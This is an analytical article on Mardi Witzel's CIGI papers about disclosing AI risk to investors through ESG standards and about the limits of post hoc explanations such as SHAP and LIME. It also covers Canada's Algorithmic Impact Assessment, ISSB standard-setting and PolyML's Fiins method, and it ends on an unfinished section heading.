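# Mardi Witzel on trust, accountability and transparency in AI systems

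## Who Mardi Witzel is and the problem she writes about

Mardi Witzel is a Canadian technology executive, board director and policy writer. Her field is AI governance, meaning the rules, procedures and checks that organizations and governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence safe, fair and lawful. She focuses on how a company or public body that uses AI can show outsiders that the system deserves their trust.

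She gives her answer at length in two papers for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. *AI-Related Risk* (2023), which she wrote with Niraj Bhargava, proposes that companies report AI risk to investors alongside their environmental and social risks. *Explainable AI Policy* (2024), which she wrote with Gonnet and Snider, argues that policy makers should ask not only whether an explanation of a model exists but also how the developer arrived at it. It covers older forms of machine learning and deliberately leaves out generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

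### Career and commercial interests

Witzel's background is in management and boards rather than computer science. She studied politics at Queen's University and earned an MBA at Wilfrid Laurier. According to the Government of Ontario's *Appointee Biographies*, she once freelanced as a reporter for The Kitchener Record and directed product management and marketing at the technology company NCR.

The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 1237/2019* (2019) appointed her in August 2019 as a public representative on the Council of the Chartered Professional Accountants of Ontario, which governs the province's accounting profession. The government's *Order in Council 1074/2025* (2025) gave her three more years from 29 August 2025. In 2024 she was also a member of Ontario's Expert Working Group for a Trustworthy AI Framework and of the AI Ethics Advisory Panel of the Digital Governance Council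 of Canada. By February 2026, the board page of PolyML, the machine-learning company she runs, described her membership in the Ontario group in the past tense and did not mention the panel.

Both papers relate to the business of companies she worked for. In August 2023 she was an associate of NuEnergy.ai, and her co-author Bhargava was its chief executive. PolyML says she served as vice president there. NuEnergy.ai teaches AI governance, designs governance frameworks for organizations and offers software, the Machine Trust Platform, that measures trust in AI. A rule that made companies measure and report their AI risk would bring customers to such a firm.

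Witzel was already on PolyML's board at that time. By July 2024 she was its chief executive and co-founder. Her co-authors Gaston Gonnet and Tim Snider were its chief data scientist and chief technology officer. An appendix to their paper presents a new technique for building explainable models, so all three had a commercial stake in rules that favour such models. Witzel remains president and chief executive, and Gonnet now chairs the board.

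### How a model learns, and why it drifts

In machine learning, developers collect past cases and have an algorithm look for patterns in them, instead of writing the decision rules themselves. Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. Its data team gathers records of old loans. Each record contains features, which are the input variables a model uses, such as income, age and existing debt, and shows whether the borrower repaid. The algorithm uses most of these records to adjust the numbers inside the model until its predictions come close to the known outcomes. The team then tests the model on the remaining records, which played no part in training.

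This is supervised learning. In unsupervised learning, there is no known outcome to train against, and the algorithm looks for structure in the data on its own. The 2023 CIGI paper understandably treats this as a separate oversight problem, since there are no known correct answers to check the results against.

Models also differ in how readable they are. A loan officer can follow a short decision tree that approves applicants whose income is above one figure and whose debt is below another. A neural network passes the same inputs through many layers of arithmetic, and even the people who built it may be unable to say why it turned an applicant down. A model is called a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. More powerful models tend to be more opaque, so a company that wants the most flexible model often gives up some ability to account for what it does.

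A model's performance can also change after deployment as the world and its data change, which is called model drift. In the 2023 paper's example, a model trained on winter temperatures will predict differently from one trained on summer temperatures. The bank's model would have the same problem if its loan records came from years of low interest rates and rates then rose, because its borrowers would have changed even if the model had not. Witzel and Bhargava regard drift as normal, something to expect and manage, and they note that some models need regular retraining.

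Approval at launch is therefore a weak guarantee. The test on held-back records measures the model's performance on past data, and retraining produces in effect a new model that nobody has approved yet. Somebody has to keep measuring performance at set intervals and have the authority to retrain the model or switch it off.

### Transparency and explainability

Witzel and colleagues distinguish transparency from explainability, two terms that policy documents often use interchangeably. They use transparency to mean how open an organization is about where, why and how it uses AI. An organization practises it by keeping an inventory of its AI systems, recording why it uses them, naming the people who answer for the results and tracking performance over time. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a particular system turns inputs into outputs. It has a technical side,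 since the explanation has to be true to what the model computes, and a human side, since a person has to be able to understand it.

An organization can be transparent about an AI system that people can't understand, and the reverse is also possible. A hospital that publishes a list of its algorithms, with the owner and error rate of each, is being transparent even if one of them is a neural network that no doctor can follow. A lender might use a five-line decision tree that anyone could follow but not tell anyone about it.

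The remedies differ too. A board can order an inventory at its next meeting, but making a black box explainable is a technical job. Developers must either rebuild the model in a readable form or add a separate method that approximates its behaviour afterwards. The 2024 paper objects to relying on such approximations where the stakes are high.

### From principles to procedures

By 2023, AI principles were plentiful. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development listed hundreds of AI policy initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the European Union. The best-known ethical frameworks covered much the same themes, including fairness, accountability, privacy and transparency, and many companies and government departments had adopted their own principles. In a 2022 IBM survey cited in the 2023 CIGI paper, 35 percent of companies were using AI and another 42 percent were exploring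 it.

Witzel and Bhargava argue that organizations adopted AI ethics principles but lacked the means to carry them out. This principles-to-practice gap is the distance between an organization's stated principles and the procedures, measurements and responsibilities that would put them into effect. For example, a company may declare that its hiring software will be fair without deciding who will test it, on which groups of applicants, with what measure and how often, or what result would require someone to stop using it and who that person is. Witzel and Bhargava also criticize governments, whose regulatory approaches at the time had prompted little practical implementation, which they call a fundamental weakness.

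The evidence behind the diagnosis is fairly thin. The authors call their evidence for the spread of principles anecdotal, and they treat the shortfall in practice as something people in the field already know. But later work points the same way. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies were still more ready to name the risks of AI than to act against them.

The 2023 paper's survey of regulation includes an example from Canada's federal government of a principle turned into a control. The principle is that when a machine helps decide a citizen's case, the decision should be fair, explainable and open to challenge. The control is the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments. Before a department uses an automated system to help make decisions that affect people's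 legal rights, privileges or interests, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The directive makes a particular official responsible for this, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme.

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. They include whether the algorithm can explain how it arrives at its outputs, whether it keeps learning while in use, and how reversible the decision is. The risk answers add up to at most 169 points, 107 of them for impact and data. The mitigation answers, on topics such as consultation, data quality and privacy, add up to at most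 77.

A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points has its risk score reduced by 15 percent; otherwise, the score stays the same. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53 percent, which is Level III. If its mitigation answers earn 62 of the 77 points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, which is Level II.

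That drop has consequences, because the level sets the duties. The table gives some of them as they stood in the directive's 2023 text.

| Impact level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or none | 0–25% | None | Machine may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Machine may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human decides | Deputy head of the department |
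| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human decides | Treasury Board |

Publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal can replace the expert review. From Level II upward, the department must also give plain-language notice, through every channel it uses to serve the public, that an automated system will make all or part of the decision. At Levels III and IV, it must also publish documentation about the system. The duty to explain grows with the level too, from a published account of common results for the least serious systems to an explanation that the department must give the client with any decision that denies a benefit or service. The directive therefore requires both transparency in Witzel's sense, through the notice, and explainability, which the individual explanations depend on.

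It also partly accounts for drift. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, then review it on a schedule. More frequent reviews are advisable where conditions change quickly or the level is III or IV. In *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat officials proposed that departments also log client complaints, unexpected impacts and times when staff overrule the system, and use those records to correct it. The Secretariat has since updated the directive, according to *Policy Summer Reading List*, a post by the advertising trade body IAB Canada.

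Kaye (2024) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that the employment and transportation agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police are among the departments that have put systems through the assessment. Kaye adds that the team in charge of it calls it a work in progress.

It still has weak points. Departments fill in the questionnaire about their own projects, and the instructions tell them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it means that not knowing lowers the score, and perhaps the level. The directive is also narrow. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits it to administrative decisions, which excludes much of the AI that federal departments use. It places no duties on companies such as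 banks or retailers, though a 2022 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, proposed some.

### Where the danger lies

The 2023 CIGI paper gives four reasons why AI needs controls of this kind even though companies have used statistical models for decades. All four concern how organizations use the technology.

One source of risk is speed and scale. A careless loan officer misjudges some of the applicants who come to one desk, whereas a faulty model can misjudge every applicant the bank has. Another is that AI is an active force, or "empowering" in the paper's word, because its output will affect somebody once a company builds it into its operations. Since that output appears to rest on evidence, it gives more power to the people who have access to it and encourages them to automate more. The life cycle also creates risk, since the hazards of collecting data differ from those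 of designing or deploying a model, and change continues after deployment. The last source is ethics. Demands for AI that is fair, explainable, secure and respectful of privacy fall on employees well outside the technical team, because data work spreads through the whole company.

Some of these are more distinctive than others. Speed and scale are features of most software, and the entry on ethics reads more like a list of obligations than a source of risk. The life cycle matters most to Witzel's argument because it makes a single sign-off insufficient for AI systems, though one might be enough for a conventional program.

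Witzel and Bhargava therefore concluded that the potential for serious harm was "more related to management and oversight" than to any special power of the technology. They saw nothing superhuman in the AI of 2023 that should put it beyond human direction. They compared ChatGPT to a smart digital librarian and described machine learning as a powerful tool that people could use well or badly. They found generative AI trickier because its training data was so vast, but thought developers could in theory still control what went into it.

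Comparing AI to a tool works for a model whose output somebody reads before acting, such as a credit score on a loan officer's screen. It works less well for an AI agent, because an agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching websites and filling in forms. When Witzel and Bhargava called AI an active force, they were thinking of outputs that people and business processes would then act on. An agent also chooses its own steps, which adds a risk that managers will miss if they plan only for misuse and neglect by people.

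## The 2023 proposal to report AI risk to investors

Witzel and Bhargava wanted somebody inside each company to answer for AI risk, and they thought a suitable reporting system already existed. Many large companies publish environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports, and the 2023 CIGI paper proposes adding AI to them. Witzel and Bhargava address their recommendations to the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which the IFRS Foundation created in 2021 to write global standards for sustainability disclosure to investors. More than 140 countries already use the foundation's accounting standards.

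### The argument from company value

Witzel and Bhargava begin their argument with an estimate by the firm Ocean Tomo that intangible assets, such as intellectual property, staff skills, reputation and customer loyalty, rose from 17 percent of the market value of the S&P 500 in 1975 to 84 percent in 2015. They count AI among these assets because it helps a company get more out of its other assets. AI can also damage a company through lawsuits, fines or a lost reputation, and conventional accounts show little of that danger in advance. Supporters of ESG reporting call such risks "pre-financial", meaning they will eventually appear in the accounts.

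Information is material if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence investors' decisions. The authors argue that if AI can change what a company is worth, some information about its AI will meet that test. They expect a threshold, which they leave undefined, above which investors would need to know about both the technology and how the company manages it.

The ISSB's draft general standard of March 2022 had four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. They came from an earlier task force on climate reporting, which asked companies to describe how they managed climate risk as well as how much they emitted. Witzel and Bhargava thought that reporting on AI under the same headings could help close the gap between AI principles and practice. They hoped chief financial officers would become responsible for monitoring AI and reporting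 on it.

The evidence for materiality is the weakest part of the proposal. Most of the growth in intangible value came before companies used machine learning widely, so it is weak evidence about AI. The authors' more direct evidence is that Google lost nine percent of its value, about US$100 billion, in one day in February 2023 after its chatbot Bard made a factual error. They acknowledge that this is a single example, and investors may have been reacting to doubts about Google's ability to compete rather than to one wrong answer. The fall does suggest that news about AI can move a share price. But the proposal also depends on investors acting on information about policies, procedures and fairness scores, and the authors don't test whether they would.

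### Three layers of disclosure

Witzel and Bhargava propose three layers of disclosure:

- enterprise-level strategy, policies and procedures, including who is responsible for what;
- policies and procedures for each use case, meaning each particular job that the company gives to AI;
- performance metrics for both levels, with the company's targets next to its results.

The proposal separates the enterprise from the use case because executives set an AI strategy for the whole firm, but business units usually choose the systems to solve their own problems. A report on company policy alone could look reassuring even if nobody had examined a system used in one department. The metrics would include accuracy, which data scientists already measure, along with fairness, bias and explainability.

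An appendix gives example questions under the ISSB's four headings, many of them close to the ISSB's own wording with AI in place of sustainability. On governance, a company would name the body that oversees AI risk and explain how it ensures the body has the right skills, how it weighs trade-offs and how responsibility passes down to individual projects. If another body oversees data, the company would explain how the two work together. On strategy, it would describe how AI might affect its cash flows and cost of capital over the short, medium and long term, and define those periods. On risk management, it would say whether it identifies and monitors AI risk centrally, use case by use case, or both. On metrics and targets, it would disclose how it defined its metrics, whether a third party had validated them and how it calculated its targets.

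That last question is modest, since a company could simply answer no. The metrics layer is the part of the proposal closest to NuEnergy.ai's own business.

The appendix suggests that companies could combine metrics for individual use cases into figures for the whole enterprise. This seems risky because a company with twenty fair systems and one discriminatory one could report a good average, even though an outsider would most need to know about the discriminatory system.

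### The gap in the industry standards

The authors looked for detail in the standards of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which list disclosure topics and metrics for each of 77 industries. The ISSB took responsibility for these standards in August 2022, according to *ISSB updates SASB standards* by the law firm Linklaters.

Witzel and Bhargava examined the standard for software and IT services, the industry they thought overlapped most with AI. Under the standard, companies reported privacy and security figures such as the number of data breaches, the number of users whose information they put to secondary uses, and the money they lost in privacy cases. They also described their policies on user privacy and behavioural advertising. The standard did not cover whether a model was fair or explainable, or how a company monitored it for drift. A software company could therefore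 report fully on privacy and security without disclosing that its credit model turned away qualified borrowers.

Adding questions to the software standard would not be enough, because companies in every industry use AI. The authors therefore favoured "horizontal" topics, which could apply across industries and vary in detail between them. They also thought developers and users might need different questions. A developer could explain why it chose its training data and how much energy training consumed. A user could report how it monitors drift, and a new standard might cover people's right to know when a machine made a decision about them. The authors left for further study whether AI developers should have their own industry standard.

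### The recommendations and the Statement of Context

The paper makes eight recommendations. Three concern scope and would have the ISSB include AI in its global standards, consider both general and industry-specific requirements, and consult on a definition of AI. Two call for a review of existing texts, to expand the questions in the general draft and to find AI risks that the SASB standards miss. The other three concern an Organizational AI Statement of Context and the reporting tiers that would depend on it.

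A company's Statement of Context would describe its role in relation to AI and how intensively it is involved. Witzel and Bhargava give six example roles: developing AI, procuring it or hosting it on a platform, in each case either for the company's own use or for use by others. They suggest borrowing from ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management systems under which organizations already describe their context. The company's answers would affect what else it had to disclose. For example, a firm that builds credit models for banks might have to account for its training data, while one that uses a purchased tool to forecast office supply orders might have almost nothing to add.

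The tiers are meant to reduce reporting for light users of AI. A company that used only low-risk or low-impact AI could cover it within its general sustainability report. A company that was intensively involved in AI, or that used it where the risk or impact was high, would be encouraged to make separate AI disclosures. This would include a light user with even one application that could seriously affect a person's rights, health, safety or livelihood.

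This is probably the most practical idea in the paper, but it is unfinished. The proposal doesn't specify how much AI a company must use to count as an intensive user, or who would check a company that placed itself in the lighter tier to save work.

### A manufacturer's disclosure, worked through

Witzel and Bhargava use the example of a manufacturer to show that industry is a poor guide to AI risk. A manufacturer may use AI to screen résumés or in a safety programme on the plant floor, as well as in its robots, so it may have material AI risks even if, unlike a bank, it appears at first sight to have none. They also warn against dismissing the risk from the robots too quickly.

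They don't fill in the disclosures for this case. The table shows sample disclosures for an imaginary pump maker that built a vision model to guide its welding robots and bought a résumé screener from a vendor. All the policies and figures are invented.

| Level | Policy and responsibility | Metric and target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | Audit committee oversees AI; every system has an owner and a yearly risk review | Systems reviewed: 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
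| Welding robots | Head of engineering; retrain the model when materials change | Misplaced welds: at most 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Résumé screening | Head of personnel; a recruiter checks a sample of rejections each month | Women's pass rate as a share of men's: at least 80% | 70% |

In its Statement of Context, the pump maker would record that it both develops and procures AI for its own use. It might call itself a light user by volume, but the résumé screener affects people's livelihoods, so the company shouldn't qualify for the lighter tier.

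The example also shows why the proposal includes metrics as well as policies. The résumé screener has an owner and a monthly check, so it would look well managed from its policies alone. Suppose that 1,000 men and 600 women applied, and that 300 men and 126 women passed the screen. The pass rates are 30 percent for men and 21 percent for women, so the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, as the table shows. At the men's rate, 180 women would have passed, 54 more than did. The gap gives the head of personnel something specific to investigate, though it doesn't prove discrimination, because the two groups may have differed in experience.

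### Harm that costs the company nothing

It is less clear that investors would need to know about those 54 women. A badly placed weld costs the pump maker money immediately. The gap in résumé screening may never cost it anything unless applicants sue or a regulator steps in, and a rejected applicant usually cannot compare results with other applicants. The company could leave out the figure if it reasonably judged that the figure would not influence investors.

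Witzel and Bhargava chose this limit deliberately. They considered double materiality, under which a company also reports its effects on society and the environment, even when those effects don't change its finances. They also mention a middle position, in which investors have reason to want to know about company practices that impose costs on the wider economy, because those costs can lower the returns on their other holdings. They accept the merits of broader disclosure but start with financial materiality because the ISSB did. A single set of global standards was close, and they saw more value in getting AI into it first and adding other kinds of information later. That was a sensible tactic in 2023, although it made the proposal depend on the ISSB's priorities.

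Other writers started from AI's effects on people. James Brusseau's *AI Human Impact* (2023), which the CIGI paper summarizes, finds existing ESG ratings inadequate for AI and offers investors a model built on common principles of AI ethics. In 2021, Henrik Skaug Sætra proposed assessing AI against the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. Sætra's *The AI ESG Protocol* (2022) classifies the effects of a company's AI by three scopes of impact and by where in the supply chain they occur. Brusseau's approach seems better suited to the pump maker's résumé screener, since unfair treatment would count whether or not it cost the company money. Sætra's would also direct attention to the vendor.

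Researchers later drew on their engagements with 28 companies to develop a framework for investors. It outlines the environmental and social impacts of AI applications to help investors judge which uses are material. It then gives them a way to assess a company's commitment to responsible AI and its specific risks. Investors can use the framework without waiting for a standard setter, but they need companies to cooperate. Witzel and Bhargava's proposal takes longer, and its main advantage would be comparability, because companies that apply the same standards answer the same questions.

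### What the ISSB has done about AI

The ISSB had already finished its general standard when the CIGI paper came out. That standard, *IFRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information*, issued in June 2023, keeps the four headings and the investor-based test of materiality. Its main text and definitions do not mention AI.

A company that applies the standard may still have to report on AI. It must disclose every sustainability-related risk that could reasonably be expected to affect its prospects, using its judgement where no specific standard covers the risk. Risks that fail this test are outside the standard. If the company devises its own metric, it must explain the definition, method and limitations, and say whether a third party validated it and, if so, which one. A pump maker that considered its résumé screener material would therefore report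 much of what the CIGI appendix calls for. If it never considered the question, nothing in the main text would direct it to AI.

The SASB standards could provide that prompt, because companies applying IFRS S1 must consider the SASB topics, although they may conclude that a topic doesn't apply. According to Linklaters, a December 2023 update replaced jurisdiction-specific references but left the standards' structure and intent largely unchanged. The ISSB's *Enhancing the SASB Standards* lists two later drafts. The first, from July 2025, would fully revise nine standards and make targeted changes to 41 more. The second, from March 2026, would fully revise three others, which BDO's *ISSB publishes Exposure Draft proposing amendments to three SASB Standards* identifies as agricultural products, meat and dairy, and electric utilities. None of the 12 standards that would be fully revised is in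 the technology sector.

In July 2026 the ISSB's staff proposed turning to that sector next. Their paper, *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (ISSB, 2026), recommends revising all six technology and communications standards, partly because of the effects of AI. The staff also considered addressing one or more subjects, possibly including AI, across all 77 industries, which was close to the horizontal topic that Witzel and Bhargava wanted. They advised against it because evidence from so many industries would be hard to collect, and because new topics might fit badly if nobody had first reviewed how each industry was defined. The ISSB (2026) reported that all 12 board members agreed on 22 July to revise the six standards, and that the next step was to prepare a draft.

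If that draft includes metrics for fairness, explainability or drift, it will fill the gap that Witzel and Bhargava found in the software standard. It will not cover the pump maker, which belongs to another sector, but the ISSB staff suggested that lessons about AI could inform later changes for other industries. Supporters of a wider rule can make their case in 2027, when the ISSB (2025) plans to ask for public views on its future agenda.

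### What companies and boards do now

Many US companies began to report AI risk without waiting for the ISSB. Public companies in the United States must describe their most significant risks in an annual filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called a 10-K. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies for AI-related terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. For 2024, 26 percent mentioned AI in the section on risks but not in the description of their business, which supports Witzel and Bhargava's view that AI risk extends well beyond technology companies.

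However, companies averaged only 2.7 sentences each on AI risk in 2024. The researchers also read 444 risk statements from 50 companies. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many disclosures were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

These results weaken the case that ESG reporting is necessary, because ordinary securities law, backed by lawsuits and SEC enforcement, had already led thousands of companies to mention AI risk. They also support asking companies more specific questions. An investor who reads that AI may produce biased results still doesn't know who tests for bias or what the tests found. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research showing that companies likewise wrote more about cyber risk after the SEC issued guidance, though scholars disagree about whether the quality improved. In 2023 the SEC adopted cybersecurity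 rules that also required companies to report on governance and risk management.

Many boards would struggle to answer the questions in the CIGI appendix. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the US National Association of Corporate Directors, includes results from a survey of public company boards with 211 responses. More than 62 percent of respondents said their boards set aside agenda time for AI, but only 23 percent of boards had assessed how AI might disrupt the company, and about 11 percent had approved an annual AI budget. The guide also warns of "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight. That could easily happen with AI metrics, since management would usually choose them and collect the data.

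Only 21 percent had audited where their companies were using AI. Without that information, a board could not write an accurate Statement of Context, and the company might put itself in the lighter tier without knowing that its personnel department was using AI to screen résumés.

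## The 2024 case against explaining black box models after the fact

A company that has found all its AI systems still has to explain what they do. If one of them is a black box, the company will usually use other software to explain its outputs afterwards. In the 2024 CIGI paper, Witzel and colleagues argue that these explanations aren't good enough for decisions that can seriously harm people.

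A post hoc explanation is one added after the fact, while an ante hoc explainable model, such as a short decision tree, is readable in itself. Witzel and colleagues object that a post hoc explanation only approximates the model, so "estimated AI" would be a better name than explainable AI. They worry less about this in online advertising or web search, but in lending, health care and law enforcement they would accept post hoc explanations only as a last resort, if at all.

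The argument draws heavily on the work of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin points out that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, which would make the black box unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the people relying on it may not know when.

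An explanation can also match a model's predictions while misdescribing how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. A regulator who trusted such an explanation might order a company to remove an input that its model never used.

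### What policy asks for

Witzel and colleagues say that policy documents rarely distinguish post hoc from ante hoc explanations. The EU's 2021 draft AI Act called for systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but did not specify a type of explanation. Amendments from 2023 would have enabled users to explain a decision to the person affected, but did not settle whether an approximate explanation would be enough. Witzel and colleagues cite *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023), which reviewed policies in the EU, the US and the UK and noted a lack of agreement on what counts as a valid explanation.

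The authors do credit a 2023 report from Canada's federal bank regulator with discussing the distinction. They also praise guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), for its range of explanation types, but overlook that the ICO's *Annexe 3* labels explanation methods as internal or post hoc. Their main complaint still holds, because a lender can't tell from a label when a post hoc method is unacceptable.

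### Four tests and the common methods

Witzel and colleagues judge an explanation by four tests adapted from earlier research on health care. Two concern the person who receives the explanation, which should be clear (unambiguous) and parsimonious (simple and concise). The other two concern the model, and require the explanation to be complete (covering the entire process) and sound (true). For example, "We refused you because your income is too low" is clear and parsimonious, but it is incomplete if the model also used debt, and unsound if the model never used income.

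The simplest post hoc method is a surrogate model. Developers train a readable model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the black box's outputs. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, does this for a single case, such as one applicant. It creates many variations on that case, gets the black box's score for each, and fits a simple model to those scores, giving the closest variations the most weight.

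A counterfactual describes a change that would alter the outcome, such as $5,000 more income turning a refusal into an approval. Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values across the records and checking how much the model's accuracy drops.

Shapley values need more explanation. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here, the players are features and the payoff is the difference between one applicant's score and the average score. Let v(S) be the change in the expected score when only the features in the set S are known. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is:

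φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are placed in random order. The second bracket is the difference made by adding i to S. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one feature and 1/3 for the set of two.

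The CIGI paper leaves out the weights and describes the Shapley value as the average of all the differences. Taken literally, that describes the Banzhaf value, a different measure that counts every set equally, as Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dimensions of Power*. Suppose an applicant's score rises by 12 points only when all three features are known. The Shapley formula gives each feature 12 × 1/3 = 4 points, which add up to 12. The plain average gives each 12 ÷ 4 = 3 points, which add up to only 9.

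In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that among methods that explain a prediction by adding up credits for separate features, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The credits must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Their SHAP methods estimate these values because the exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With 50 features, there are more than 500 trillion sets of other features to consider for each one.

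The table shows how Witzel and colleagues rate these methods. It also includes Fiins, which is PolyML's own method, and the Rashomon approach, in which developers build many models and choose the most readable of those that perform about equally well.

| Method | Clarity | Parsimony | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate models | Medium | High | No | No |
| LIME | Medium | High | No | No |
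| Counterfactuals | Medium | High | No | No |
| Permutation importance | Medium | High | No | Yes |
| SHAP | High | High | No | No |
| Exact Shapley values | High | High | No | Yes |
| Rashomon | Medium | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| Fiins | High | High | n/a | Yes |

These are the authors' own judgements, and the paper reports no experiment to support them. The soundness ratings are the most debatable. If a lender tests the actual model and finds that $5,000 more income would change the result, that statement is true of the model, even though it leaves a lot out. Exact Shapley values are rated sound but can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that they can rank a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction above one that matters. Naudot and colleagues give an example in which all three features affect the outcome, but each gets a value of zero because gains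 and losses cancel.

### When two columns hold the same information

The paper's most concrete complaint is that SHAP splits credit among correlated features. If many features carry similar information, each gets a small share, and a reader may overlook their combined contribution.

Suppose a linear credit model contains two identical income columns, perhaps because the bank merged two databases. Lundberg and Lee's rule for linear models, which assumes that features are independent, scores each feature by multiplying its weight by the applicant's distance from the average. If an applicant earns $20,000 more than average and each income column adds 0.3 points per $1,000, each column gets 6 points. The applicant's account is also four years older than average, at 2 points a year, so account age gets 8 points. Account age therefore ranks first, although income added 12 points in total.

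The even split between the columns is also arbitrary. Because the columns are identical, a model that put a weight of 0.6 on one and zero on the other would give each applicant the same score as the original model. Its explanation would attribute 12 to one income column and 0 to the other, and rank income first. So two models that always produce the same scores can have different explanations.

Another version of SHAP accounts for the correlation. Whichever income column is added first gets all 12 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 6 however the model splits the weight. This is more consistent, but account age again ranks highest. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more generally that somebody has to decide which features count as players and which are redundant, and that this choice can change the explanation.

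One reply is to group correlated features before assigning credit. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat each group as a single player. Income then gets 12 points and ranks above account age. Grouping also reduces the calculation. If a developer sorts 50 features into five groups, there are only 16 sets of other groups to consider for each group. A related measure, the Owen value, divides credit between groups and then within them. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, note that modern SHAP software includes the Owen value, but that the results depend heavily on how people define the groups. Jullum and colleagues accept that there is no gold standard for choosing groups and suggest trying several groupings.

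Witzel and colleagues are right that a ranked list of SHAP values can hide the most important influence on a decision. But their income example is a weak reason to reject post hoc methods altogether, because a competent developer can fix it in an afternoon.

### How stable the explanations are

The paper also calls post hoc methods "very unstable" and says that slightly different data, or a different model, will probably produce a completely different explanation. Recent tests support a milder version of this claim.

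LIME and KernelSHAP (a common way to estimate Shapley values) both rely on random samples, so a second run on the same applicant gives somewhat different numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares this noise with the effect of sorting numerical values into bins, for example replacing exact incomes with income bands. Binning barely changed the rankings of features. For LIME, rerunning the method changed the ranking more than binning did. Earlier research cited in the paper had found that binning could change SHAP results substantially, so the question remains unsettled.

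The choice of method also affects how stable an explanation is. In a test on synthetic data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) estimates stability by running each method 50 times on every data point. A lender could run a similar test before sending an applicant the main reason for a refusal, and hold the letter back if the reason keeps changing.

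### PolyML's alternative

Fiins, short for feature importance insights, reverses the usual order. Developers first search the data for a small set of predictive features, then build a model from those features alone. The paper calls this ex ante feature identification. When several features carry the same information, Fiins keeps the best one and lists the others as proxies. The second income column would be listed as a proxy instead of being assigned half the importance.

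*MinShap* (2026) shows that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the others are known. Picking the features with the highest values therefore won't always find the best small set, and a better method for choosing them is needed.

Witzel and colleagues say that Fiins can reduce hundreds or thousands of features to between three and seven in most cases, and that a problem rarely needs more than three to explain over 90 percent of "what is explainable". With two or three features, people can plot the data before training a model and see, for example, where defaults cluster. This is probably the method's most attractive quality, but it is lost with four or more features.

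The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret. If the best possible model could account for only half of the variation in repayments, 90 percent of the explainable part would be 45 percent of the whole. Readers would need to know what method and data were used to estimate that limit.

The paper gives no algorithm, named dataset or benchmark. Its appendix is presented as a case study, but the paper calls the example, which predicts credit card delinquency from unemployment and spending on durable goods, "not necessarily correct". PolyML does not appear to have published a technical paper on Fiins since. The company's product page, *With Fiins AI, users can identify the most important variables or features*, advertises analysis of datasets with hundreds of thousands of features but reports no results. PolyML describes the method as proprietary. Under Rudin's definition, any proprietary function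 is a black box, however simple, so Fiins uses a black box to select features even if the finished model is open.

### What a short list of features leaves out

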